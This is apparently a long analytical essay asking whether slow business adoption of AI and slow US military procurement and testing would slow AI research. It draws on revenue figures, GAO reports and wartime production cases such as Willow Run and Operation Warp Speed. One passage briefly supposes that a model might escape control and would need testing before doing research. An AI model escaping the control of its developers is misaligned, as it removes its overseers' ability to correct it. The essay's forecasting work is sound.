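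AI will probably spread faster than electric motors did. A company can subscribe to it in an afternoon without putting up a building, and AI agents can do some of the reorganising, for example by converting old records or writing the software that connects two systems. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it. An AI that could do a remote employee's whole job would also need less reorganisation than one that helps with parts of many jobs. So the 40 years factories took are a poor forecast for AI, though David's reasons for the delay still apply.

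Electric motors did not design better electric motors, so slow electrification only delayed the benefits of electricity. Slow adoption of AI could also slow the research that improves AI, because users may be paying for that research.

### From users to chips

By Todd's figures, revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google grew about 15-fold over 2024 and 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Growth should have been slower if slow adoption were already limiting what AI companies can spend on chips.

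The share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 25% over roughly the same part of 2026, a 1.4-fold increase. The revenue also comes from consumers and from abroad, but it grew so much faster than the share of businesses using AI that much of the growth must have come from existing customers spending more. A software company that moves from a few chatbot subscriptions to hundreds of coding agents can increase its spending 50-fold, and the Census Bureau will still count it as one business that uses AI.

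Revenue can therefore grow quickly while adoption spreads slowly, but not indefinitely. If a company spends 1% of its payroll on AI and increases that 4.7-fold every year, as fast as AI revenue grew in 2025, its AI spending exceeds its present payroll after three years. Before then, AI has to replace a lot of the company's labour, make the company much bigger or gain many more customers. All of these depend on companies reorganising, which is slow.

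In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs. The price of a given amount of AI output has fallen, but agents use so much more of it that total costs have risen. Still, 60% of respondents expected to spend more the following year.

Because cost limits adoption, a chip shortage can slow adoption, just as slow adoption can limit the supply of chips. When chips are scarce, AI companies have less reason to cut prices, and some customers ration their use of AI agents.

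How much revenue matters to research depends on the strength of the economic loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the part of this loop that runs through training compute depends on the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability and the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute. Both still need to be estimated.

Suppose the first elasticity is 0.6 and the second is 0.5, which gives this part of the loop a strength of 0.3. If the software loop has a strength of 0.75 and nothing else contributes, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates. If customers can't make much use of better models and the first elasticity is only 0.3, the total falls to 0.9 and progress gradually slows. A software loop with a strength of 1.2 would exceed the threshold of 1 by itself, so progress would accelerate in both cases.

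This calculation treats slow adoption as a permanently weaker response to better AI. If customers respond fully but three years late, the total in the first case is still 1.05, and the economic loop takes longer to have its effect. Surveys can't yet distinguish a delay from a weaker response.

Adoption can also affect what AI learns to do. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which economic activity produces data that improves AI. If hospitals and insurers hardly use AI, developers will have less data on how work there goes wrong. AI progress would then be more likely to accelerate only in narrow tasks, such as writing faster training code.

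### AI companies as their own first customers

An AI company can use its own model for research without having to persuade anyone else to adopt it. Its staff can use a new model before release, and they know its weaknesses better than any outside customer. The company also has fewer obstacles than the insurer, because its code and experiment logs are already in a form that AI can read, and a failed experiment wastes compute but doesn't harm policyholders.

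Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor exaggerates the gain, but the company reorganised its work within months of getting better models, while most executives surveyed at other companies found no effect. Averages for the whole economy are therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI research will adopt AI. Gallup's industry figures support this, with 44% of technology employees using AI every day, compared with 16% of all employees.

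An AI company can also keep its best model for itself. It then loses the sales that the model would have brought in but still earns money from older ones. Slow adoption may reduce the lost sales, because an insurer that is still reorganising around last year's model doesn't yet need this year's. But software companies are probably among the biggest spenders, and they can switch their coding agents to a rival's better model in a day. An AI company can therefore afford to keep a model internal for a few months, but if it does so for years, it could lose its most valuable customers.

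### What investors expect

Investors can pay for chips long before customers do, as with Anthropic's nearly $50 billion of data-centre and chip debt. Suppose a company spent $20 billion on compute last year, with $8 billion from customers and $12 billion from investors, and now wants to triple its spending to $60 billion.

| Money from customers | Needed from investors to reach $60 billion | Total budget if investors repeat last year's $12 billion |
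|---|---|---|
| Triples to $24 billion | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| Doubles to $16 billion | $44 billion | $28 billion |
| Stays at $8 billion | $52 billion | $20 billion |

In this example, how many chips the company can buy next year depends more on investors' willingness to fund it than on revenue from customers. If investors are willing, it can buy all the chips it wants even without revenue growth, but if they are cautious, it falls far short even if its revenue triples.

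But investors are betting on future customers, so their willingness to invest depends on what they think adoption will bring. The executives who answered the four-country survey expect gains too small to justify current spending on AI. The American executives were the most optimistic, and they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by about 2.25% over three years. The same gain across the whole world economy would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year. Companies are spending more than $1 trillion on AI equipment in 2026, according to the Goldman Sachs figures that Lichtenberg cites. To earn back that much every year, AI companies and their suppliers would have to collect about 40% of the gain, and they would need more to cover electricity and staff.

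That would be an unusually large share for a supplier, so investors must expect AI to do much more than executives expect. The investors could be right. Executives know their own firms but may know little about where AI is going, and businesses have recently adopted AI faster than they predicted. But people have also overestimated its effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, and only 14% reported a year later that it had.

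### When weak adoption would starve the loop

Weak adoption would cut the supply of chips if existing customers stopped increasing their spending before enough new ones replaced them, and investors concluded from this that the revenue would never come. Either event alone would do less damage, because investors have tolerated poor returns for years and a company with fast-growing revenue can survive some doubts about the distant future.

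A cut in chips would then have to slow research. The effect would be greatest if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself, or if useful experiments kept needing as much compute as before. A slump in 2027 could delay AI research by years if people were still doing essential parts of it. The same slump might come too late to stop the software loop if AI had already taken over the research and the loop could accelerate on installed chips.

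People who see AI as a "normal technology", which spreads only as fast as institutions adapt, therefore have good reason to predict slow change in insurance or retail. Their prediction extends to AI research only if the economic loop is necessary and depends on those industries.

A slowdown caused by weak adoption should look different from one caused by a shortage of memory or electricity. If adoption were weak, AI companies' revenue would grow more slowly even as their models improved, and chip rental prices would fall because suppliers had more chips than customers wanted to rent. Lenders would charge AI companies more or demand stronger guarantees, and companies would cancel orders that suppliers could fill. The most direct sign would be slower growth in compute for experiments, but AI companies rarely publish that figure.

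In 2026 chip rental prices rose and Microsoft had more demand than it could serve, which suggests that supply was short. When supply is short, extra customers mostly push up prices, because factories can't quickly make more chips. If somewhat fewer businesses had adopted AI that year, AI companies would probably have bought nearly as many chips.

Weak adoption could at first speed up AI research, and the slowdown might follow only a year or two later. If customers had used OpenAI's products a fifth less in 2025, about a tenth of the company's chips would have become free, enough to raise its compute for experiments by perhaps 22%. The lost revenue would have made it harder for the company to pay for its next data centre later.

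## Case studies of military procurement and testing

A company can start using AI by taking out a subscription, but before an armed force can use a new weapon, it has to decide what the weapon should do, find the money, have a manufacturer build it, test it and train people to operate it. In the United States this takes more than a decade for the most expensive weapons. Such delays limit how quickly AI can change warfare, but they could slow AI research only if that research depended on military procurement.

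### From requirement to fielding

An American weapon programme usually begins when a military service, such as the Army or the Navy, writes a requirement stating what the weapon must do. The service then asks for money through the president's annual budget request, and Congress decides how much it gets.

Congress can also stop a service from retiring old equipment to pay for new. Steckler's (2026) study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the example of the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire it and buy a drone that copes better with jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked the plan.

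Once the service has the money, it signs a contract with a manufacturer, which designs the weapon and builds prototypes. Engineers test whether the prototypes meet the specification. The manufacturer then makes a small batch, and ordinary military users try the weapon in realistic conditions before full production begins. The weapon reaches "initial operational capability" when some units have it and can operate and maintain it.

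The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took 11 years on average to do so. Another 17 are expected to take more than 12 years, which is probably optimistic. Eight programmes that GAO examined closely had postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests, without moving their final date. Six more had no final date because of delays.

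The 11-year average also leaves out programmes that never deliver anything. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development. The Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. But GAO's list consists of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, including nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, so its averages are a poor guide to how long a cheap drone would take.

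GAO blames much of the delay on the Pentagon's practice of fixing requirements years in advance and then judging a programme by whether it meets them, even if the threat or the technology has since changed. The companies that GAO holds up as models build a basic version first, let customers use it and improve it in repeated cycles.

The Pentagon has a faster procurement route, the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO tracked on this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, meaning that nobody had yet shown it working in realistic conditions. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight still have immature technology. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. Faster approval helps when the technology is ready,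 but it can't do much to shorten the time engineers need to develop it.

### What the law requires of testing

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars a major programme from going beyond a small first production run until it has completed operational testing. Its section on the *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable. The director, a presidential appointee, must approve the test plan in writing and later report the results to Congress. The manufacturer's staff may not help run the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

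Under the law, a computer simulation can't replace the field test. This matters for forecasts in which AI designs weapons very quickly. Even if an AI could simulate a missile perfectly, somebody would still have to build several missiles and fire them, unless Congress changed the law.

However, the rule limits only production, so the Pentagon can send a weapon into combat before the tests are complete, as long as the director reports on it as soon as practicable. The limit applies only to major programmes and parts of the missile-defence system, although Steckler describes the testing duty as covering all weapons. Programmes on the five-year route don't legally count as major programmes, however much they cost.

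Testing also takes up a large part of the development budget. The research organisation RAND estimated its share at 21% for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (2004). These figures are more than 20 years old, but RAND found no clear trend over the previous two or three decades. Simulation and better instruments had made individual tests cheaper, but weapons had become more complex and needed more tests. AI could also make each test cheaper and weapons more complex, so it may not reduce the overall amount of testing.

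If testing took the same share of an aircraft programme's time as of its development cost, abolishing it would shorten an 11-year programme to a little under nine years. This estimate is rough, because a test can take months without costing much. It also assumes that the weapon works. When a test reveals a fault, the repair may take far longer than the test did, but skipping the test would leave the fault in the weapon.

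### Fire Scout and THAAD

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of decisions. The study uses drones as its main example and draws on interviews and Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer. Steckler chose the cases to illustrate obstacles, so they can be used to explain how delays happen but not to estimate how common delays are.

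The MQ-8C Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that finds targets for ships. The Navy received an urgent request for it in 2011 and awarded a $262 million contract in 2012. The aircraft flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of further development and safety assessments. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

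Six of the seven years between contract and clearance came after the first flight, while engineers were still developing the aircraft as well as testing it. A first flight is therefore a poor sign that a weapon is nearly ready. The later accidents suggest that the Fire Scout's problems were real, so clearing it in 2014 might only have meant that they occurred in the fleet instead of in testing.

THAAD, which shoots down ballistic missiles, took longer. The Army awarded the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995, but the interceptor failed its tests for years. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first system entered service in 2008, 13 years after testing began. THAAD is now essential to defending American and allied forces in the Middle East.

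Lockheed's explanation is fairly credible because the company partly blames itself. If the explanation is right, the programme lost more time later than it tried to save early on. But nobody can rerun the programme at a slower pace, so the case doesn't show how much sooner a careful team would have finished. Intercepting a missile in flight was also very hard, so a careful team might have failed many tests too.

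AI could shorten this kind of delay by finding design faults before anyone builds a prototype. It would help less with manufacturing faults, such as a badly made seal, because even a perfect design doesn't prevent them.

### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and similar systems within 18 to 24 months. The program had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which fly into their targets and cost roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

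The shortfall had more to do with funding, management and manufacturing capacity than with testing. The Pentagon gave Replicator no budget of its own, to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. The money came from the services, which made the team use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and two separate offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its warhead. American manufacturers also had little capacity to build drones in large numbers.

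More testing might have helped. Steckler reports that limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. Replicator also gave units no new guidance on how to use the drones, so the drones would not have been immediately useful even if they had arrived on time.

Fire Scout, THAAD and Replicator were slow for different reasons, and a reform that fixes one might do nothing for another. A single drone office with its own budget could have helped Replicator, but it would not have stopped THAAD's missiles from missing. Not every American programme is slow. A small company took the LUCAS attack drone from contract to combat in under a year.

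### Maven and the speed of software

Software can spread much faster. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps military staff find and process targets in images and other intelligence. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

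That is at least a 50-fold increase in targets processed, but processing targets is only one step in a military operation. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. If staff could process 5,000, something else limited the number of strikes, such as aircraft, munitions, human approval or a shortage of targets worth hitting. The figures also don't measure how many of the targets were correct. Steckler argues that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

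Maven still avoided most of what delayed the other three programmes. Adding Claude to it required no new factory or airframe, and its users already had computers and a stream of data. The developer could replace a failed update without recalling anything. But the Pentagon had been working on Maven since 2017, so the jump to 5,000 followed years of preparation.

The advantage shrinks when the software has to run inside a weapon. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone's small processor perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. A heavier processor needs a bigger battery, which a cheap drone can't lift. Software updates can also introduce faults, and THAAD was failing tests after upgrades as recently as 2020.

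But modest AI can make existing hardware much more useful. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a study by the think tank CSIS that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These drones all still need at least one human pilot.

### How far behind would the armed forces be?

Approval times affect AI differently from a single missile, because there is always a newer model to approve. Suppose an armed force takes a year to approve an AI model, always starts with the newest one and begins the next approval when the last one ends. Each model enters service when it is a year old and stays until its replacement arrives a year later. The armed force is therefore one to two years behind the AI companies, but in the long run its models improve as quickly as the companies' models do.

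Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from 1–2 years to as little as two weeks. If approval took two weeks in the same example, the models in use would be two to four weeks old.

If an intelligence explosion made AI progress ten times as fast, an approval delay of one to two years would put an armed force behind the AI companies by what used to be 10 to 20 years of progress. The armed forces would therefore have a stronger reason to abandon slow approval as AI progress sped up.

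### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has been trying to speed up procurement. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a special procurement route the preferred one for all software in weapons. In November 2025 the Pentagon published a strategy for changing the rest of the system, and in December a defence law made some similar changes. The Pentagon has abolished its slow formal process for writing joint requirements and replaced the offices that ran separate programmes with executives who each control a group of related weapons.

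A single executive might have prevented the split over the Switchblade. But since 2001 one office has controlled the F-35 fighter for all three services that fly it, and the programme still had over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Abolishing the requirements process also removes a source of guidance on what industry should build. Earlier administrations tried many similar reforms, and a history published by the Army in 2011 describes the goal of those from 1960 to 2009 as "elusive".

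GAO's latest averages don't measure the effect of the new reforms, because they cover programmes that began under the old rules. If the reforms cut the time for a new major programme from 12 years to six, a programme that started in 2026 would deliver in 2032. Earlier signs of success would include more programmes starting with mature technology and fewer postponed tests.

The Pentagon also has fewer staff to carry out the reforms. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, without assessing the effects. Most programmes that answered GAO's questions reported problems with their acquisition workforce.

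### Cuts to the testing office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to eliminate any work the law didn't require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office's civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year and get weapons to the troops faster.

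GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and were overseeing some types of weapons they knew little about. Staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months.

The office has since recovered some posts, and GAO counted 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. That is still almost four programmes per civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts. These figures exclude the office's military staff.

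The cuts may not even save time. A major programme still needs the director to approve its test plan and to issue a report before full production. If too few people are available for this work, programmes could be delayed. The cuts are more likely to speed up programmes that the office no longer oversees or that choose the five-year route. Some of the office's staff worry that the services will use that route to avoid tests.

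Congress has limited further cuts. The December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also protects seven testing programmes, including one for cybersecurity, until the end of September 2027, though the Pentagon can obtain exceptions. The law created an alternative testing route for software, which is a more targeted way to save time than cutting staff.

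Outsiders will find it harder to judge the results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to ask why. If weapons now arrive sooner but work less well, the public may learn about the faster delivery long before it learns about the worse performance.

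### Does testing slow adoption or speed it up?

Steckler argues that cutting tests could slow adoption, because soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an available AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

The Army had a similar problem with the Shadow, a surveillance drone that it began pairing with Apache helicopters in 2014. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army continued the pairing until 2025. Ordering units to adopt a system therefore doesn't ensure that they use it.

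These cases are stronger evidence that trust matters than that formal testing does. Steckler attributes the captain's hesitation to a lack of guidance and training, which a test report would not have supplied. The Shadow had already flown hundreds of thousands of hours, and crews rejected it because they knew its limits. Testing it alongside Apaches could have exposed the problem early, but only if senior officers had been willing to take the results seriously.

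Ukraine is the best counterexample. Its soldiers adopted drones that had had very little official testing, because they could try them at the front and discard the bad ones. One told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it". This works when a drone is cheap and a failure usually means losing only the drone, but it is a bad way to find faults in a missile-defence system or in an autonomous weapon that might attack its own side.

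How much testing a system needs depends on how much harm a failure would do and how quickly users would notice it. Testing can also be faster without being less rigorous. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies test repeatedly during development, when faults are still cheap to fix, instead of leaving most of the testing to the end.

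### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse the armed forces' terms. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed Pentagon contracts without the safeguards Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations.

One company's refusal is unlikely to keep AI out of the armed forces for long if its competitors are willing to sell. Google declined to renew its contract for Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Maven continued without it. Changing suppliers takes time, though, especially when staff have built their work around one company's model. A joint refusal by all the leading companies would be a much greater obstacle, but it seems unlikely given the contracts with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

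The dispute could affect AI research if a company lost important researchers or a lot of revenue because of it. There is no sign that it slowed Anthropic much, since METR found in October 2026 that the company's models were improving faster than before.

### China

Chinese companies make over 80% of the world's commercial drones and many of the batteries, motors and simple chips that go into other countries' drones. American rules restrict the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes drones about 100 times as expensive to build in the United States. China could therefore probably expand drone production much faster than the United States in a crisis.

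But production is only one of the eight obstacles. China's share of the drone market is weak evidence of how long its armed forces take to test a weapon, train operators or persuade commanders to rely on AI. Steckler thinks China has invested more in spreading new technology, but gives no delivery times to compare with GAO's.

Competition may matter more for its effect on American rules. Steckler attributes much of the political support for faster procurement to rivalry with China and the war in Ukraine. Evidence that Chinese forces were fielding better AI would probably increase that support, so delays during an intelligence explosion may be shorter than today's.

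### Why these delays say little about AI research

Each of Steckler's eight obstacles has some counterpart in AI research, but the resemblance is often weak:

| Obstacle | Example in the armed forces | Closest counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry powerful processors | Improvements get harder to find |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Researchers reluctant to use AI, of which there is little sign |
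| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Managers decide which teams get chips |
| Politics | Congress kept the Global Hawk flying | Local opposition to data centres |
| Industrial capacity | Cheap drones need Chinese parts | Shortages of memory and electricity |
| Testing | Field trials before full production | Experiments to find out whether an idea works |
| Integration | Units need new training and airspace rules | AI agents need access to code and experiment logs |
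| Human oversight | Commanders approve strikes | People review code that AI has written |

The constraints most likely to slow AI research are diminishing returns, the need for experiments and the supply of chips. Their strength doesn't depend on how long the military takes to approve equipment. Finding out whether experiments limit AI research requires studying those experiments, which run on a very different timescale from military tests. Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in about half an hour, while THAAD's developers needed three years to reach their first test. Training a frontier model takes much longer, but a failed training run doesn't endanger a ship's crew as faulty naval equipment can.

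The consequences of a mistake could make the two cases more alike. If a company feared that its next model might escape control or help someone build a weapon, it might want to test the model thoroughly before letting it do research, and a government could require such tests. The tests would delay the software loop directly, but the delay would come from rules for AI developers rather than from weapons procurement.

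Military spending could also affect the economic loop if AI companies relied on it to buy chips, but so far the amounts look small. The Pentagon's latest budget request, which Congress has not yet approved, includes $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend more than 170 times as much on capital equipment in 2026. The Pentagon also buys AI in other ways, but its spending would have to be many times larger before a procurement delay had much effect on the supply of chips.

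At present, the AI boom may be slowing military production more than military production is slowing the AI boom. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that it has to compete with data-centre builders for engines, because manufacturers such as Caterpillar use the same engines in the generators that AI companies buy in bulk.

Slow procurement could more plausibly delay the industrial loop of robots and factories. Suppose a company needs an Army order for 10,000 robots to pay for its first large factory. If the order arrives three years late, so does the factory, along with any robots it would have made for other factories. The delay would be much shorter if a car maker or a private investor paid for the factory instead.

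## Historical cases of rapid production

Procurement takes years in peacetime partly because there is little urgency. In an emergency, governments can spend freely, suspend rules and tell companies what to make. *AI 2027* relies on this when it argues that superintelligent systems could convert industry in about a year. Its main example is a Ford factory that was producing a bomber an hour three years after an Army request. In that case and in three later emergencies, money and authority removed some delays but barely shortened others.

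### Ford's Willow Run bomber plant

In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft. American factories then made about 6,000 a year. The Army wanted Ford to mass-produce the B-24, a heavy bomber that another company had designed. Aircraft makers doubted that a carmaker could do it. Assembly Magazine quotes the president of one aircraft company as saying, "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight." The magazine counts 15,000 parts in a car of the period and 450,000 in a B-24.

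A published *Chronology* of the plant, which Ford built near Ypsilanti, Michigan, gives the main dates:

| Date | Months since the Army's request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | 0 | The Army sends Ford letters of intent |
| April 1941 | 2 | Ford breaks ground |
| September 1942 | 19 | The first B-24 leaves the plant |
| February 1943 | 24 | A Senate committee begins investigating the plant's problems |
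| June 1943 | 28 | Employment peaks at 42,506 |
| August 1943 | 30 | The Army Air Forces confront Ford over repeatedly missed schedules |
| March 1944 | 37 | The plant completes a bomber every 63 minutes |
| June 1945 | 52 | Production ends with bomber number 8,685 |

Ford completed the first bomber about halfway through the three years and spent the other half learning to build it quickly. William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to organise arms production, had expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Since he forecast the delay so well, Ford's own mistakes were probably not the main cause.

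Five months after Willow Run's first bomber, Senator Harry Truman said there was "virtually no production" at the plant (Evening Post, *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants*, 1943). One reason was difficulty keeping workers. Edsel Ford, the company's president, told senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them to join the armed forces (Northern Advocate, *Delay In Willow Run Production*, 1943). Many workers had nowhere to live. In August 1942 the police evicted some who were camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions, and the first temporary apartments for families opened a year later.

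Ford also found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the B-24 and that many contradicted one another, so it redrew the whole bomber. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing it, and each change required expensive alterations to the assembly line. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

*The Production Record*, a chapter in the Army Air Forces' official history, describes how the government dealt with such changes. Factories kept building a standard model and separate modification centres altered the finished aircraft, so a bomber that left the assembly line was often not yet ready for combat. At their peak, the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

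In April 1943 Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. A year later its employees built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about 17 per working day. This was still short of the 20 a day that Edsel Ford had promised for the end of 1943. In September 1944, when Ford was planning to increase the rate further, the government cut its order because it now needed the larger B-29.

Money and authority gave Ford the building, as well as materials that civilian companies couldn't get, but they couldn't quickly provide experienced workers and managers. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the whole aircraft programme. Although Ford's is the most famous case of wartime speed, *The Production Record* also says that Ford, for all its resources, got into production later than most other airframe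 makers.

The industry's total output, measured by weight, rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, or 2.6-fold a year. The scarcest input changed as the industry grew. Shortages of machine tools delayed many companies until the end of 1942, and shortages of aluminium did so until the summer of 1943. After that, manufacturers worried most about skilled labour.

Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each year has grown almost as fast as wartime production did. Part of that growth comes from better chips, so the comparison overstates how quickly chip factories have increased their output. Still, AI companies already have something like wartime growth, which leaves less room for an emergency to speed it up.

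### The LUCAS drone

The best recent American example is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that flies into its target. Steckler reports that SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025. American forces used it against Iran on 28 February 2026.

Testing and deployment overlapped. In early December the drone was still flying with inert payloads at an Army range in Arizona. Its intended warhead did not yet exist, and safety certification was still to come, according to *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025). But some of the drones had been at a base in the Middle East since November.

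The Pentagon also saved design time on LUCAS by copying Iran's Shahed drone. Alexander Downes, a security scholar quoted by Aerospace America, says LUCAS only gives the United States something its adversaries already had. Another expert in the same article thinks it is too early to tell how effective LUCAS has been. The program shows how fast the Pentagon can field a weapon, but it is not yet clear whether the haste affected how well the drone works.

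Producing the drones in volume took longer. After the war began, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the stock was "in the dozens" and that full-rate production had not started, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*. At about $35,000 each, even the whole $30 million would have bought only about 850 drones.

The Pentagon is trying to fix this. It owns the design, so several companies could build the drone, as the Deccan Herald notes, and by mid-March it was planning mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that in November a company called Machina won $9 million to prove that its robots could build LUCAS in container-sized factories close to the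 fighting. A robot factory that armed forces can ship to where they need it is a small piece of the industrial loop, but so far Machina has only a contract to demonstrate one.

### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine has achieved both speed and volume in drone production. It makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. At that rate of use, all the drones in the LUCAS contract would have lasted a little over two hours. Most of Ukraine's drones are small "first-person-view" models, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

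War removed several institutional obstacles. Senior officers at first dismissed these drones as low-tech, but changed their minds when the alternative was losing more territory. The war also cut approval times from years to weeks. But Ukraine had cost advantages that urgency can't create. One manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of the American figure, and Ukrainian companies can use cheap Chinese parts.

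Replacing the Chinese parts and training pilots remained slow. Ukraine has worked for years to replace the parts and still needs them. Pilots take about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was still recruiting.

Ukraine waited much longer for fighter jets. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let it have F-16s, and top pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but they took several more months to have much effect, and there were crashes linked to pilot error in that time. Ukraine was equally desperate for both weapons. The wait for jets was longer largely because they are more complicated and Ukraine's forces lose more when one fails.

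American and European drone makers are turning to civilian manufacturers for help expanding production, according to Shephard's *November drone digest* (2026), much as the Army once turned to Ford.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is the clearest case of a government shortening tests without abandoning them. Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. A company finishes each stage of trials, studies the results and raises money before starting the next, and it builds a factory only when approval looks likely. To save time, Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, paid companies to prepare later trials and manufacture doses while earlier trials were still running, and the government accepted that it would lose the money if a vaccine failed.

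Moderna, a biotechnology company, gave the first volunteer a dose of its vaccine in March 2020. It began the second stage of trials in May and the third, with 30,000 people, in July. Regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, a week after Pfizer's. Pfizer took no development money from the programme but had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

Biological processes took up most of the remaining time. The two doses of Moderna's vaccine were four weeks apart, regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second, and the trial could not show that the vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught the virus. A surge of infections that autumn shortened the wait.

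Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, thanks to years of research on coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines. A superintelligent designer could have saved only a few of the eleven months between design and authorization. It might have helped more by predicting which vaccines would fail, but regulators would still have wanted evidence from human trials.

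Manufacturing lagged as well. The programme's original goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. One contractor in Baltimore had to throw away enough of a third vaccine for about 15 million doses after mixing up the ingredients of two products.

### From three years to one

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains how *AI 2027* uses Willow Run to arrive at its estimate of a one-year conversion. He attributes Ford's speed to almost unlimited money, strong government support, talented managers and the company's existing ability to build and staff factories. Superintelligent systems would supply the managerial talent themselves, and *AI 2027* predicts that they would also have the other advantages.

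Investors would pay for the chance to own part of a superintelligence. Governments would cooperate for fear of falling behind China. In Alexander's example, full automation makes the economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%. After three years the first economy is 3.4 times its original size and the second about twice, a gap that no government could easily accept. The AI systems might also be very good at persuading officials. An AI company could buy factories, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

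Officials in the 1940s needed three years, so by this argument a superintelligence might need one. Alexander says he is sceptical but can object only on "vague heuristics", while the scenario's forecasters have done the research.

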